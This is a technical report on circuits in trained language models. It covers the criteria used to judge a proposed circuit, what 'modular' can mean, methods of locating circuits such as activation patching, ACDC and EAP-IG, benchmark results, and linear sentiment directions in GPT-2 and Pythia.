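# Circuits and modular subroutines in trained language models

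## What a circuit is and what would make it a subroutine

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that causes a specified behaviour, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or adding two numbers. The networks discussed here are language models, which take in text and score every word or word fragment that might come next, using millions or billions of numerical weights that training adjusts automatically. Nobody writes down the procedure the trained model follows, and it is not obvious from the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures by examining the inside of the network, and looking for circuits is one of their main methods.

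Circuits may also resemble the subroutines of a computer program. In the rest of this report, a subroutine is a circuit that performs one operation, serves several tasks, and can be altered without affecting unrelated tasks. If models contain subroutines, researchers may be able to trace a fault to one of them and, with a single repair, fix every task that depends on it. If not, a researcher who has worked out how a model does one task may have to start almost from scratch on the next.

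The idea began with image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined individual neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 and argued that the weights between neurons often form algorithms that people can understand. For instance, a neuron that detects curves has strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors arranged along the same curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. The researchers also speculated that similar circuits form across different models and tasks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, applied the approach to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but only to toy versions with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, then traced a circuit for a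 task found in ordinary language through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model.

### One sentence through a transformer

Wang and colleagues worked with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a reader would complete with "Mary". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

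Each layer then updates the stream twice. If h stands for the streams at all positions as they enter the layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer.

In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel. A head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. At the final "to", a head computes a query vector from the stream and compares it with a key vector from each position so far. The better the match, the more weight that position receives. The head then takes a weighted average of value vectors from those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at "to". Elhage and colleagues stressed that separate matrices determine where a head reads and what it copies. A head that attends to "Mary" might copy the name, or only its position in the sentence. GPT-2 small has twelve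 layers with twelve heads each.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It first multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The entries of the longer list are the block's neurons. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe heads as mainly routing information and MLP blocks as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

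After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at "to" into a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" in this example. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name received only 49% of the probability on average, because a sentence like this can also continue with words that are not names. The logit difference measures only the choice between the two names, so a circuit found with it explains only that choice.

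### From a sum to a graph

Layers add to the stream and never overwrite it. Written out in full, the stream after any layer is therefore

token and position vectors + the outputs of all attention heads so far + the outputs of all MLP blocks so far.

The input to an attention head in layer 9 is a sum with a separate term for each earlier component. A researcher can change the term from one head in layer 5, leave the other terms as they are, and run the rest of the model to see the effect. This is why the model can be drawn as a graph. The components are its nodes, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output, even many layers further on. Components are connected by addition, but attention and MLP blocks are nonlinear, so their outputs are not simple sums of the earlier terms.

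A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) requires it to connect the inputs to the logits and to behave on the task as the whole model does. The behaviour has to be measurable, in practice a set of prompts with a score, and the researcher must also decide what counts as a node. The models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if the nodes are whole heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are single neurons.

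Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing several features with the same neurons. Researchers still dispute how far this holds in large language models. If it does hold, two circuits may contain the same neuron without having any operation in common.

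### Faithfulness, minimality and completeness

Three criteria, which Wang and colleagues introduced, have become the usual way to judge a proposed circuit. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, state them with a mask. Number the nodes from 1 to N and give each a value mᵢ, which is 1 if the node belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Let zᵢ be the node's normal activation on some input and z̃ᵢ a replacement value. Then run the model with every activation set to

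mᵢ · zᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) · z̃ᵢ

so that nodes in the circuit keep their activations and all others take the replacement.

Faithfulness measures how closely the masked model's output matches the full model's. The 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary-and-John task gave a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This figure depends on the value used to replace the activations of heads outside the circuit. Zero is the crudest choice. Wang and colleagues used the average activation over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but preserves the grammar and the fact that names are present. Their circuit therefore explains how the model picks between names, but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

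A minimal circuit contains nothing superfluous. In mask terms, this means preferring the circuit with the fewest 1s among those that are equally faithful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of minimality. The weakest requires only that the circuit contain some component whose removal breaks it. A stronger one requires that no group of components can be removed without breaking it. The strongest, which is what people tend to imagine when they hear "minimal", requires that no smaller faithful circuit exist anywhere in the model.

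Completeness asks whether the circuit has left out anything the model really uses. Suppose, as Wang and colleagues do, that a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either one succeeds. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. It is also as small as a faithful circuit can be. But an engineer who disabled C₁ in the hope of removing the behaviour would find it intact, because C₂ would still be running. The proposed remedy is to damage both the circuit and the full model in the same way and check that they still agree. If F is the average score, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of nodes within C, then

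|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. With K equal to C₁, the first term collapses and the second does not.

The test is hard to pass. There are too many sets K to try them all, but when Wang and colleagues searched for sets with large gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the original score. They also tried a simpler circuit, without the heads that take over when the main ones are missing. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head version's, but random knockouts more easily showed that it was incomplete. High faithfulness alone is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the whole mechanism. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses a test that needs less computation, which is to remove the entire circuit and check whether the model can still do the task.

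### Five things "modular" can mean

None of these criteria involves comparing one task with another, but a claim that a network is modular usually does. "Modular" can refer to at least five separate claims, and some can be true of a circuit when the rest are false.

The most modest claim is localisation, which says that a small set of parts performs the task. Testing it means keeping only those parts and checking that the score holds up, then removing them and checking that it falls. Removing almost any part lowers the score somewhat, so Li and Subramani compare the fall with the effect of removing a random set of the same size and mix of components. They calculate necessity by subtracting the accuracy without the circuit from the accuracy without the random set, then dividing the result by the intact model's accuracy. If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the random set and 35% without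 the circuit, the necessity is 0.5.

A localised part may not recur across inputs. A circuit averaged over a thousand prompts could blend several mechanisms, each active on only some of the prompts. Li and Subramani therefore extract a circuit for each prompt separately, collect the components that appear in at least half of these circuits, and measure how much of a typical single-prompt circuit these shared components make up. They call this property consistency. Barez and colleagues propose paraphrasing a prompt and checking whether intervening on the same parts has the same effect.

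Reuse means that several tasks depend on the same part, and here it is not enough to count shared components, since a shared component may do different work in each task. The better test runs one task with only another task's circuit left intact. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, run the model on a prompt from task A and replace everything outside task B's circuit with values from a corrupted version of that prompt, one altered so that the right answer changes. They then compute

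(score with only B's circuit − corrupted score) ÷ (clean score − corrupted score).

A result near 1 means B's circuit can perform task A, and a result near 0 means it cannot. The choice of tasks also helps distinguish similar operations from similar wording. Five models used similar circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words, but different circuits for calculating an expression and only spelling it out.

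A network can use separate parts for separate tasks without sharing an operation that both tasks need. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained small networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. A single addition routine could have handled both. The researchers froze the weights and searched for the subset that each sum needed. Using only the weights for the first sum, a recurrent network had 100% accuracy on that sum and 1% on the second. With those weights deleted, its accuracy was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second, so it had learned addition twice. The result comes from toy networks and does not settle what large language models do, but it shows that training does not always merge two copies of an operation.

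Specificity is the claim that a part matters to the tasks that need its operation and not much to others. Li and Subramani test a task by removing its own circuit, then the circuits of other tasks, and comparing the damage. Barez and colleagues compare a single circuit's effect on the target behaviour with its effects on a set of controls. These methods can give different results. If a task is so fragile that removing any circuit breaks it, its own circuit will look unspecific by the first method, even if that circuit hardly matters to other tasks. The controls also have to include tasks that don't need the operation. A component that every task needs, perhaps because it does early processing of the text, would pass any test of reuse, but nobody could safely alter it.

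The last claim, combination, is that parts can work together on something none of them does alone. Mondorf and colleagues test it by merging two masks, so that a node stays active if it belongs to either circuit, and running the merged circuit on a third task. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) instead ask whether a trained network has already split a task into subroutines, each in a subnetwork that can be ablated (switched off) while the others keep working. The alternative they consider is that the network matches new inputs to learned templates without dividing the task. Csordás and colleagues point out that combination does not imply reuse, because a network could assemble a solution from parts and still keep duplicates of the same part.

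### Where the comparison with software may fail

A function in an ordinary program, such as one that sorts a list, has all five properties more or less by design. It sits in one place and runs the same lines on every list. Any part of the program can call it, code that has nothing to sort doesn't call it, and programmers can chain it with other functions. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) uses the same parallel to motivate the search for parts that several tasks share.

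A transformer, however, has no instruction for calling a subroutine. Its layers run once each, in a fixed order, every time it processes a token. If an operation is in layer 10, a computation in layer 5 cannot use its result in the same pass, and the network may need a second copy of the operation in an earlier layer. Functions can also have private working variables, whereas heads and MLP blocks all write to the same residual stream, so changing one may alter what every later component reads.

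A program that loses a function it needs will normally stop with an error, but a language model can sometimes compensate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. A model may therefore have been using a part even if removing it does no visible harm.

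## How researchers locate a circuit

A model can compensate for a missing part, so researchers who delete parts one at a time may overlook some that the model normally uses. Much of the work on circuits instead relies on copying activations between two runs of the model on nearly identical prompts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow that most such studies share. Researchers choose a behaviour, write prompts that elicit it and pick a metric. They then intervene on the model's components and keep those that affect the metric. Finally, they test the resulting circuit by ablating everything else.

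### Matched prompts and a metric

The prompts usually come in pairs. A clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt differs from it as little as possible but requires a different answer. To study subject-verb agreement, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* pairs "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which should continue with "is". The two prompts have the same length, topic and grammar, so moving an activation from one run to the other mainly changes the model's information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

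The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment tests. In the Mary-and-John sentence, a researcher can replace the second "John" with "Sally", which leaves the model no reason to prefer either name. The researcher can also swap the two names so that "John" becomes the right answer, as *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) does. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that inserting a random name can change the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random one. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of corruption and metric can change which components look important. They recommend swapping a key word for a similar one. Adding random noise to the token vectors is also common, but it may push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

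For a task with one right answer and one obvious wrong one, researchers usually measure the difference between the two answers' logits. Some tasks have many right answers. For example, a model that reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" can correctly continue with any number above 41, so researchers add up the probabilities of 42 to 99 and subtract those of 00 to 41. Researchers can also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved from its normal one. It works for any task because it doesn't require a list of right answers, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour.

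### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. As an invented example, suppose that the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 4 on the clean prompt. On the corrupted prompt, where the names have traded places, it is −2. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the output of one attention head with that head's output from the clean run. Later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream, and the logit difference comes out at 1. The head has recovered

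(1 − (−2)) ÷ (4 − (−2)) = 3 ÷ 6 = 50%

of the gap between the two prompts. This does not mean that the head does half of the work. Later components respond to the change in their own ways, and the percentages for different heads need not add up to 100.

Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), use "denoising" for patching a clean activation into the corrupted run, which finds activations that are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches a corrupted activation into the clean run and finds activations that the behaviour needs. The two methods can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising one breaks the behaviour, while denoising one has no effect. A study that patches in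 only one direction can therefore miss a whole class of components.

Ablation removes a component's contribution and doesn't require a matched prompt. The simplest kind, zero ablation, sets the contribution to zero. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that grade other models' answers, suggests it when no contrasting pair exists. But training has fitted the later layers to each head's typical output, which may be far from zero, so zeroing a head can break the model even if the head carried nothing relevant to the task. Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, so it removes only what varies among those prompts.

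Noising also removes only information that varies across inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) treats it as a third kind of ablation, called resample ablation. Its advantage is that the component takes the replacement value on some real input, whereas an average of many activations may be a value that never occurs.

### Nodes, edges and paths

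Overwriting a head's output, as in the example, is node patching. Every later component that reads the stream sees the change, so the experiment shows that the head matters but not which later component uses its output. Edge patching is more precise, because it changes what a single later component receives. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* applies it to a whole circuit at once by setting the input of each component v to

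Σᵤ [ iᵤᵥ · zᵤ + (1 − iᵤᵥ) · z′ᵤ ]

The sum runs over all earlier components u, and iᵤᵥ is 1 if the circuit contains the edge from u to v and 0 if not. The value z′ᵤ is u's output in the corrupted run, and zᵤ is its output in the current run. The current output may differ from u's clean output because u may have received some corrupted inputs.

Path patching tests a longer route, such as one from a head in layer 5 through a head in layer 9 to the logits, while the other routes keep their original values. Wang and colleagues used it to find the Mary-and-John circuit, although they tested the finished circuit by ablating nodes. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so nobody can test them all except in very small models. There are fewer edges, but even GPT-2 small has 32,491 if the nodes are heads and MLP blocks.

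### Pruning one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC). It begins with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, so that it reaches a component only after dealing with the later components that read from it. At each edge it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model M and of the circuit C that remains. It deletes the edge e for good if

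KL(M ‖ C without e) − KL(M ‖ C) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, says ACDC rediscovered the complete circuits for the Mary-and-John task and the task with the years. Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, concluded only that it recovers most of a circuit that researchers had found by hand.

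ACDC tests each edge with its earlier deletions in place. If a model has two copies of a mechanism, an algorithm that noises each edge separately may discard both, whereas ACDC deletes only the copy it tests first. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete. ACDC is also slow because it needs roughly one run of the model per edge.

### Estimating the effect of a patch

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, avoids most of these runs by estimating what each patch would do. Let z be a component's activation on the clean prompt, z′ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and L the metric. The estimated effect of replacing z with z′ is

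(z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which L changes with each entry of z. One backward pass, as in training, computes the gradients for all components, and two forward passes compute the activations. For an edge from u to v, researchers take the gradient with respect to v's input, because zᵤ is one of the terms summed to form that input.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by linear extrapolation from the clean prompt, so the estimate can be wrong because transformers are nonlinear. Suppose the metric equals a component's activation z up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values of z. The clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0. Patching in the corrupted activation would lower the metric from 1 to 0, but attribution patching gives the component a score of zero because the slope at z = 3 is zero.

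*Have Faith in Faithfulness* proposes edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. If x and x′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score of an edge is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂(input to v), for k = 1, …, m

with m usually set to 5. If z in the invented case rises evenly with the blend, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first of these and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The true effect is −1, and more steps would bring the estimate closer. The blends also make KL divergence usable as the metric. On the clean prompt itself, the divergence from the model's normal output is zero and so is its gradient, which leaves plain attribution patching with nothing to work with.

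*Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested whether circuits found by attribution patching reproduced the model's behaviour on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Earlier support for the plain method had come from how many nodes its circuits shared with circuits found by hand. For subject-verb agreement, the plain method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because it underrated the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block. EAP-IG avoided this mistake, and its scores correlated above 0.8 with those from exact patching on every task. However, it did not always match exact patching in faithfulness. With the logit difference as the metric, its circuits for the Mary-and-John task levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

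Relevance patching keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

(z′ − z) · ρ

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that works backwards through the layers, dividing the output score among each layer's components and aiming to keep the total constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat quantities such as the attention weights and the divisor in the rescaling step as fixed during the backward pass. They handle the MLP block's nonlinear function similarly. This function is often GELU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. GELU reaches its minimum near an input of −0.75, where its gradient is almost zero. Relevance patching instead uses the ratio of output to input, which is about 0.23 at that point, so the neuron still receives credit.

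Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs for the Mary-and-John task, in eight models. Relevance patching improved most on attribution patching for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had almost no correlation with exact patching (0.006), while relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. Most of this evidence comes from a single task, although relevance patching also matched integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and relevance patching often select quite different components for the same task, so a good match with exact patching does not settle which circuit is right.

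The table gives the approximate cost of scoring every edge in GPT-2 small on one pair of prompts.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | about 32,500 | none |
| ACDC | up to about 32,500 | none |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance patching | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with 5 steps | about 6 | 5 |
| EAP-IG variant that blends activations layer by layer, 5 steps | about 60 | about 60 |

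The gap between exact patching and attribution patching grows with model size. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 2,235,025 edges. Exact patching would need a run for each edge, while attribution patching would still need three passes.

### Searching without corrupted prompts

All of these methods depend on someone writing good corrupted prompts, and most score each component separately. Some alternatives learn a mask over all components at once, an approach that returns later in connection with string editing. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, learn how much noise each component can tolerate. They replace the activation hᵢ of component i with

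λᵢ · hᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) · εᵢ

where εᵢ is random noise with the component's usual mean and variance, and λᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts every λᵢ together. One part of the objective keeps the noisy model's output close to the original, and another penalises the information that gets through. Components whose λᵢ stays high form the circuit.

The method takes its name from the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping only as much information as a prediction needs. In GPT-2, its edge circuits were more faithful than those from ACDC and attribution patching on the Mary-and-John task and the years task. It did worse than ACDC on the years task when the circuit was limited to a few nodes, possibly because that task has no single right answer. Researchers still need corrupted prompts to test the circuits, though not to find them.

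In *Beyond Patching* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts. For each of 100 examples of a task, they average the gradients of the model's weights over five paraphrases, which reduces the effect of the wording. They then use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in the gradients from each layer's attention heads and MLP matrices. A component ranks highly if the gradients in its part of the layer point the same way across examples and the component accounts for much of the main directions.

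On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M, the method's rankings were about as good as those from EAP-IG or better. For the Mary-and-John task, its ten highest-ranked heads all belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues described, and EAP-IG did equally well. The method is mainly useful because it is more convenient and depends less on wording. It ranks components but does not identify the edges between them.

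### Patching part of a vector

Patching a whole activation may move more than one piece of information. When a model adds 17 and 25, the residual stream at some position may record that there is a 1 to carry, along with much else, and no single entry of the vector need correspond to the carry. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to patch. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the update as

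h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the stream on the original prompt and h_c is the stream on a second prompt. R is a matrix whose k columns have length 1, are at right angles to one another, and span the subspace to be patched. Rᵀh_o and Rᵀh_c are the streams' coordinates in that subspace. The formula takes the difference between these coordinates and adds it back in the full space, leaving everything outside the subspace unchanged.

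As a made-up example in two dimensions, let h_o = (3, 1), h_c = (0, 5), and let R have the single column (0.6, 0.8). The coordinate of h_o along this column is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and that of h_c is 4. Multiplying the difference, 1.4, by (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.84, 1.12), and adding this to h_o gives the new vector (3.84, 2.12). Both entries have changed, but only the component along R's column is different.

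To find R, the researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, such as column addition with a variable for the carry. The causal model predicts what each swap should do. For example, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Training adjusts only R, not the language model's weights, until patched runs give the predicted answers as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which patched runs give the predicted answer. DAS tests only whether the network contains a variable the researcher has already thought of, and it does not by itself trace a route from input to output.

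### Scoring the methods

The most direct test of a search method is to run it on a network whose circuit is already known. The compiler Tracr produces such networks by turning short programs into the weights of tiny transformers. Conmy and colleagues reported that ACDC fully recovered the circuits of these models when it ablated with zeros, but the methods seemed to fall short when they used patched values. Miller and colleagues traced the failure to how the correct circuit had been defined. One of the programs computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. An edge in its compiled model carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every prompt. Patching from another prompt leaves this information intact, so the edge looks unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct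 circuit and to search for it, all three methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

Tiny compiled networks are far tidier than trained ones, so this is a minimum standard. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues covers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and four kinds of task: the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It measures faithfulness, f, on a scale where 0 is the logit difference with every component ablated and 1 is the full model's. Since any single circuit depends on an arbitrary choice of size, the benchmark measures f for circuits that range from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. With Cₖ as the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the edges, it then computes two areas:

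circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

circuit–model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A high CPR means that the method finds components that help with the task. A CMD near 0 means that the circuits behave like the full model and include any components that hurt its performance on the task.

EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. Attribution patching of whole nodes scored 0.38, probably because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges as part of the circuit. Other methods sometimes did better than EAP-IG. On the harder science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, for example, plain attribution patching had a slightly better CMD, 0.18 against 0.22.

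Exact patching of each edge was not reliably better than the faster methods that approximate it. Its CMD for the Mary-and-John task was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. In another model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, it separated true edges from false ones less well than random scores did. They suggest that exact patching was so slow that they had to use too few examples, and that the effects of patching edges separately may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Correlation with exact patching is therefore an imperfect standard, though it is the main evidence for relevance patching.

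The benchmark's other half tests how well methods locate a specific variable. DAS did best overall, while sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as more interpretable features, did no better than the raw entries of the activation vectors. Scores depended heavily on the variable. In Llama-3.1 8B, DAS averaged 94% accuracy across layers for the answer to a multiple-choice question, but only 54% for the carried digit in an addition problem. Either the model doesn't carry the way people are taught to, or DAS failed to find where it does.

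A public competition on the same benchmark later in 2025 improved some of these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team averaged the scores of several search methods and raised the CPR for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 with EAP-IG. A CPR this far above 1 means that the circuits favour the right name much more strongly than the full model does, so they perform the task well but do not describe how the model behaves. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training examples. Its circuits came especially close to the full model on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama their CMD was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues found that no circuit method was clearly the best.

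A third team added nonlinear functions to DAS. This raised its accuracy for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%, but a simplified version brought no improvement for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method that is flexible enough can find almost any variable, including one the model does not use.

### How the ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues' score of 87% for their 26-head circuit came from one method of ablating the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other methods. When they ablated edges instead of nodes, at the token positions specified by the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. This is awkward because the original hypothesis was about edges at specific positions. The score fell when they ablated at every position or used values from single prompts instead of averages. Some combinations gave scores below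 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two hypothetical prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4 ÷ 5 = 80%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (50% + 200%) ÷ 2 = 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives substantially higher scores for Wang and colleagues' circuit.

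Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but differed from it on many individual sentences. Such variation may come partly from datasets that mix several mechanisms, a problem discussed in the comparison across six tasks.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task, and they do not single out one ablation as correct. For instance, zero ablation would include in the circuit the mechanism that detects that a name should come next, which Wang and colleagues' mean ablation leaves out. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. The studies' faithfulness scores therefore cannot simply be ranked against one another, even when the circuits are for the same model.

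## Sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia

Research on sentiment inside language models predates the transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which updates a single internal state as it moves through a text, to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training data had no labels showing which reviews were favourable. Yet a threshold on just one of the network's 4,096 units classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier that used every unit.

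The "sentiment neuron" also affected what the network wrote. Fixing its value at 1 made the network generate favourable reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it generate unfavourable ones, although some of these contained a kind sentence. But while the unit tracked sentiment accurately and influenced the output, it was not the only place where the network stored sentiment. A classifier does almost as well without the unit, and one that uses 100 randomly chosen units can do better than the sentiment neuron alone.

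Examining single neurons can also miss a property, because a transformer can represent it along any direction in its residual stream, and this direction usually involves many entries of the vector.

### Five ways to find a direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a direction representing sentiment in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open models. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), keeps the main results and adds longer reviews and more models.

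Much of the work uses prompts like "I thought this movie was perfect, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive or both negative, and the next word should match them, as "great" or "terrible" would. Since several words would fit, the metric is the average logit of a set of positive words minus the average logit of a set of negative ones.

They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and tried five ways of finding the direction that separates positive from negative:

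- Mean difference subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones.
- Logistic regression trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart and uses its weights as the direction.
- K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters without seeing the labels, then draws a line between the centres of the clusters.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which also ignores the labels, finds the direction along which the vectors vary most.
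- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that swapping values along it changes the model's answer.

Only DAS takes the model's output into account. The other four methods could find a direction that separates the adjectives perfectly but that later layers never use.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that the similarity between two methods' directions ranged from 0.73 (DAS and k-means) to 0.99 (logistic regression and mean difference). No method's direction had a similarity above 0.03 with a random one. They concluded that the five methods' directions were all noisy versions of one direction.

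The published version supports this for Pythia-2.8B, where the lowest similarity is 0.70, but less clearly for other models. The lowest similarity is 0.59 in Qwen-1.8B, 0.46 in Gemma-2B and 0.30 in StableLM-3B. Two directions with a similarity of 0.30 are 73 degrees apart, which is much closer than chance but hard to call the same direction.

The directions pick out emotionally charged words in ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues took words with extreme values along each direction from web pages and asked GPT-4 to label them positive, negative or neutral. For GPT-2 small, the labels matched the direction for 78% to 89% of the words, depending on the method. The published version gives 81% to 91%, but it prints the same five figures for Pythia-2.8B, so one set is probably a mistake.

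To test whether the model uses the direction, the researchers patched activations only along it, using values from a review of the opposite sentiment. The table shows how often this reversed Pythia-1.4B's answer, using the best layer for each method. The treebank is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences in which people have labelled every phrase. The test used 460 pairs of phrases that the model had classified correctly.

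| Method | Toy reviews reversed | Treebank phrases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

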